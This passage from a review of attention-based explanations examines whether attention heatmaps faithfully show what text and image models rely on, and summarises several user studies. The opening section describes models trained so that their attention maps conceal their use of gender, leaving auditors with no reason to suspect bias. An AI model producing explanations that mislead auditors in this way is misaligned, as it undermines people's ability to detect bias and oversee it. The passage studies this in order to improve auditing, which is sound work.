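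The LSTM could use the pronouns while giving them little attention because it passes information to neighbouring positions before attention is applied. When Pruthi and colleagues set the trained model's remaining attention to pronouns to zero, it still classified more than 99 per cent of the biographies correctly. A simpler model, which did not pass information between positions, fell to about 50 per cent in the same test. It had offset the low weights with much longer vectors for the pronouns. A plot that multiplies each weight by the length of its vector could reveal the simpler model's reliance on pronouns, but not the LSTM's.

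Three graduate students looked at biographies highlighted with the attention weights of LSTMs that predicted whether someone was a surgeon or a physician. The training data contained few female surgeons and few male physicians, which encouraged the models to use gender. The students saw 50 examples from each of three models, all about 96 per cent accurate. The third model was trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial method, which rewards attention weights that differ from the original model's.

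| Model | Predictions the students thought gender had influenced | Trust in the highlighting (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66% | 3.00 |
| Penalty on gender words | 0% | 2.67 |
| Adversarial training | 0% | 1.00 |

The adversarial model usually put all its attention on one uninformative word, and the students didn't trust it. The penalised model highlighted words such as "medicine", which seemed like good reasons, and the students trusted it almost as much as the original model.

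The trust scores are weak evidence, because each student gave only one rating per model. The averages of 3.00 and 2.67 come from totals of 9 and 8, a difference of one point. The answers about gender agreed almost perfectly, but the negative option was that the student had "no reason to suspect" that gender had influenced the prediction, which is weaker than believing that it had not. The instructions also described the highlighted words as those thought responsible for the prediction, so the students may only have reported whether a gendered word was highlighted. Even so, an auditor who relies on the map would see no reason to suspect a biased model.

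Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, object that changing the training objective changes the model under study, so a model trained to mislead is not evidence that ordinary training produces misleading attention. They prefer to test standard models by masking the words ranked most important, retraining, ranking the remaining words again and repeating. Ranking the words again matters when a text contains several clues. For example, if they mask "great" in "The movie is great. I really liked it", the retrained model can use "liked", and the next ranking can identify it. Across eight datasets, they found that faithfulness depended on both the model and the task.

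Their objection is a sound defence of ordinary attention, but it doesn't help someone auditing a model whose training history is unknown. Pruthi and colleagues leave open whether ordinary attention weights are informative, and argue that any insight from those weights depends on knowing how the model was trained. This applies to routed models too. Their designers, with no intention to deceive, often add terms to the training loss that shape the router's selections, such as load-balancing penalties.

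### Whether heatmaps help people predict mistakes

Researchers can test whether an explanation helps people predict when a model will fail, rather than whether it looks sensible. Akula and Zhu (2022) did this in *Attention cannot be an Explanation* with 180 people from a university's psychology subject pool who had no background in computer vision or machine learning. They first saw bird photographs with the predictions of VGG-16, an image-recognition network. One group saw only these predictions, while eight other groups also saw explanations, made by a different method for each group.

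In the test, participants judged which images the network would classify correctly. Justified positive trust is the percentage of the network's correct predictions that a participant expected to be correct, and justified negative trust is the percentage of its errors that the participant expected. Reliance is proportional to their sum. Someone who always expects success scores 100 and 0, and someone who tosses a coin scores about 50 and 50. Both sums are about 100, so only a higher sum indicates that a participant can tell successes from failures.

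Five methods produced heatmaps of the image. Trust and reliance in the groups that saw them did not differ significantly from those in the group without explanations. Two other methods did significantly better. One described the influence of concepts such as stripes, and the other showed how an image would have to change to get a different answer. On a scale from 0 to 9, participants rated the usefulness of the heatmaps between 1.5 and 2.1, compared with 6.1 to 7.4 for the three methods without heatmaps. Heatmaps also did not help participants recognise which of three networks was the most reliable.

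The title's claim does not follow from these results, because the experiment didn't test attention weights. It used VGG-16, a convolutional network with no attention heads. What the study calls "attention" is a set of heatmaps from methods such as Grad-CAM, which uses gradients, and LIME, which changes parts of the image and observes the effect.

Even with real attention weights, a lack of effect on trust would not show that an explanation was false. A heatmap could correctly show that the network used the bird's head both when it identified the species and when it confused two similar ones. That heatmap would be faithful, but it would do little to help people predict errors. The groups also averaged 20 people, so a modest benefit could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Still, the study gives designers a reason not to assume that a heatmap will help people without technical training.

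### Doctors' ratings and the effect of the display

In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025), five medical experts each classified 200 research articles by type of study, such as randomised trial or systematic review. They saw a prediction from the transformer XLNet with its probability, and in most conditions the abstract also showed the model's real attention weights, averaged over the heads of the last layer.

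The doctors rated the probability above 4 out of 5 for helpfulness, but the highlighted words no higher than around 3. Ratings also depended on how the weights were drawn. For systematic reviews, a coloured background averaged 2.58 and bars under the words averaged 1.75, even though people can usually compare lengths more precisely than shades. A low rating may therefore reflect the drawing as well as the weights themselves.

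The doctors reported lower mental demand with a coloured background than with plain text, but they rated their performance highest and their frustration lowest with plain text. These differences are uncertain because there were only five participants. The model also classified the articles very accurately, with an average F1 score of 0.97, so the doctors may have had little need to know its reasons. Carvallo and colleagues measured how helpful the displays seemed, which does not establish whether they were faithful to the model's reasoning.

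Doctors can also help to define where a model's attention should fall. In *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about medical images. Three doctors helped to design the questions and checked that each one required looking at a marked region of the image, such as an organ or a lesion. One measurement divides the region's share of the attention by its share of the image's area. If a region covers 10 per cent of an image and receives 20 per cent of the attention, its score is 2. Like a reader's rating, this score measures plausibility. A high score means that the model attends where an expert would look, but not that its answer depends on what is there.

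The same study also showed, through an intervention, that where the models attended affected their answers, which the comparison with marked regions could not have established. Results on six sets of medical questions improved when the models were blocked from attending to image regions that their most visually sensitive heads had identified as less relevant.

Measuring people's performance instead of their opinions doesn't necessarily show whether an explanation identifies the words the model used. In *Evaluating self-attention interpretability through human-grounded experimental protocol* (2023), 100 employees of a data science consultancy classified texts with words shaded in blue, for example as descriptions of horror films or comedies. Higher accuracy and faster responses counted in favour of an explanation. But shading "terrifying" could help people recognise a horror film even if the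 model had ignored the word.

Highlighting can itself bias people's judgments of which words mattered to a model. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) asked 100 crowd workers how important a particular word had been to a model, and reports that adjacent words influenced their answers. Some of the importance values shown were random. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) examined other possible biases, including the larger coloured area of long words and readers' own beliefs about which words matter. Neither study used attention weights, but highlighted attention maps use the same kind of display.

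### What readers of a routed map would need to see

None of these studies used a model with routed attention, and we found no user study of maps from such models. Readers of those maps would face the same difficulties, and others that ordinary highlighting does not create.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a routed model uses gender to predict someone's occupation, and the attention map's cell for "Ms." is blank. If the map hatched excluded tokens, the auditor could tell whether the router excluded the word or the head gave it a tiny weight. In either case, gender could still influence the prediction, because the position of "medicine" may already contain information from "Ms.", as neighbouring positions did in the LSTM.

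An auditor who sees a dark cell in an attention map also needs to see the gates, because the cell is a false alarm if its gate is nearly closed. In MoA, one number beside each row of an expert's map would show how strongly the router scaled that expert's output for the receiving token. A SwitchHead map would also have to show the gates for the source tokens and which projection each gate belongs to.

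Readers might like the display less with the extra information. The doctors rated bars low, which suggests that a more precise drawing can seem less helpful, so asking readers which version they prefer would be a poor test. Researchers could instead show some readers only the attention weights, and others the weights, gates and excluded tokens. Both groups would predict whether changing "Ms." to "Mr.", along with the matching pronouns, would change the model's answer. Researchers would then run the model on the changed text to see which readers were right.
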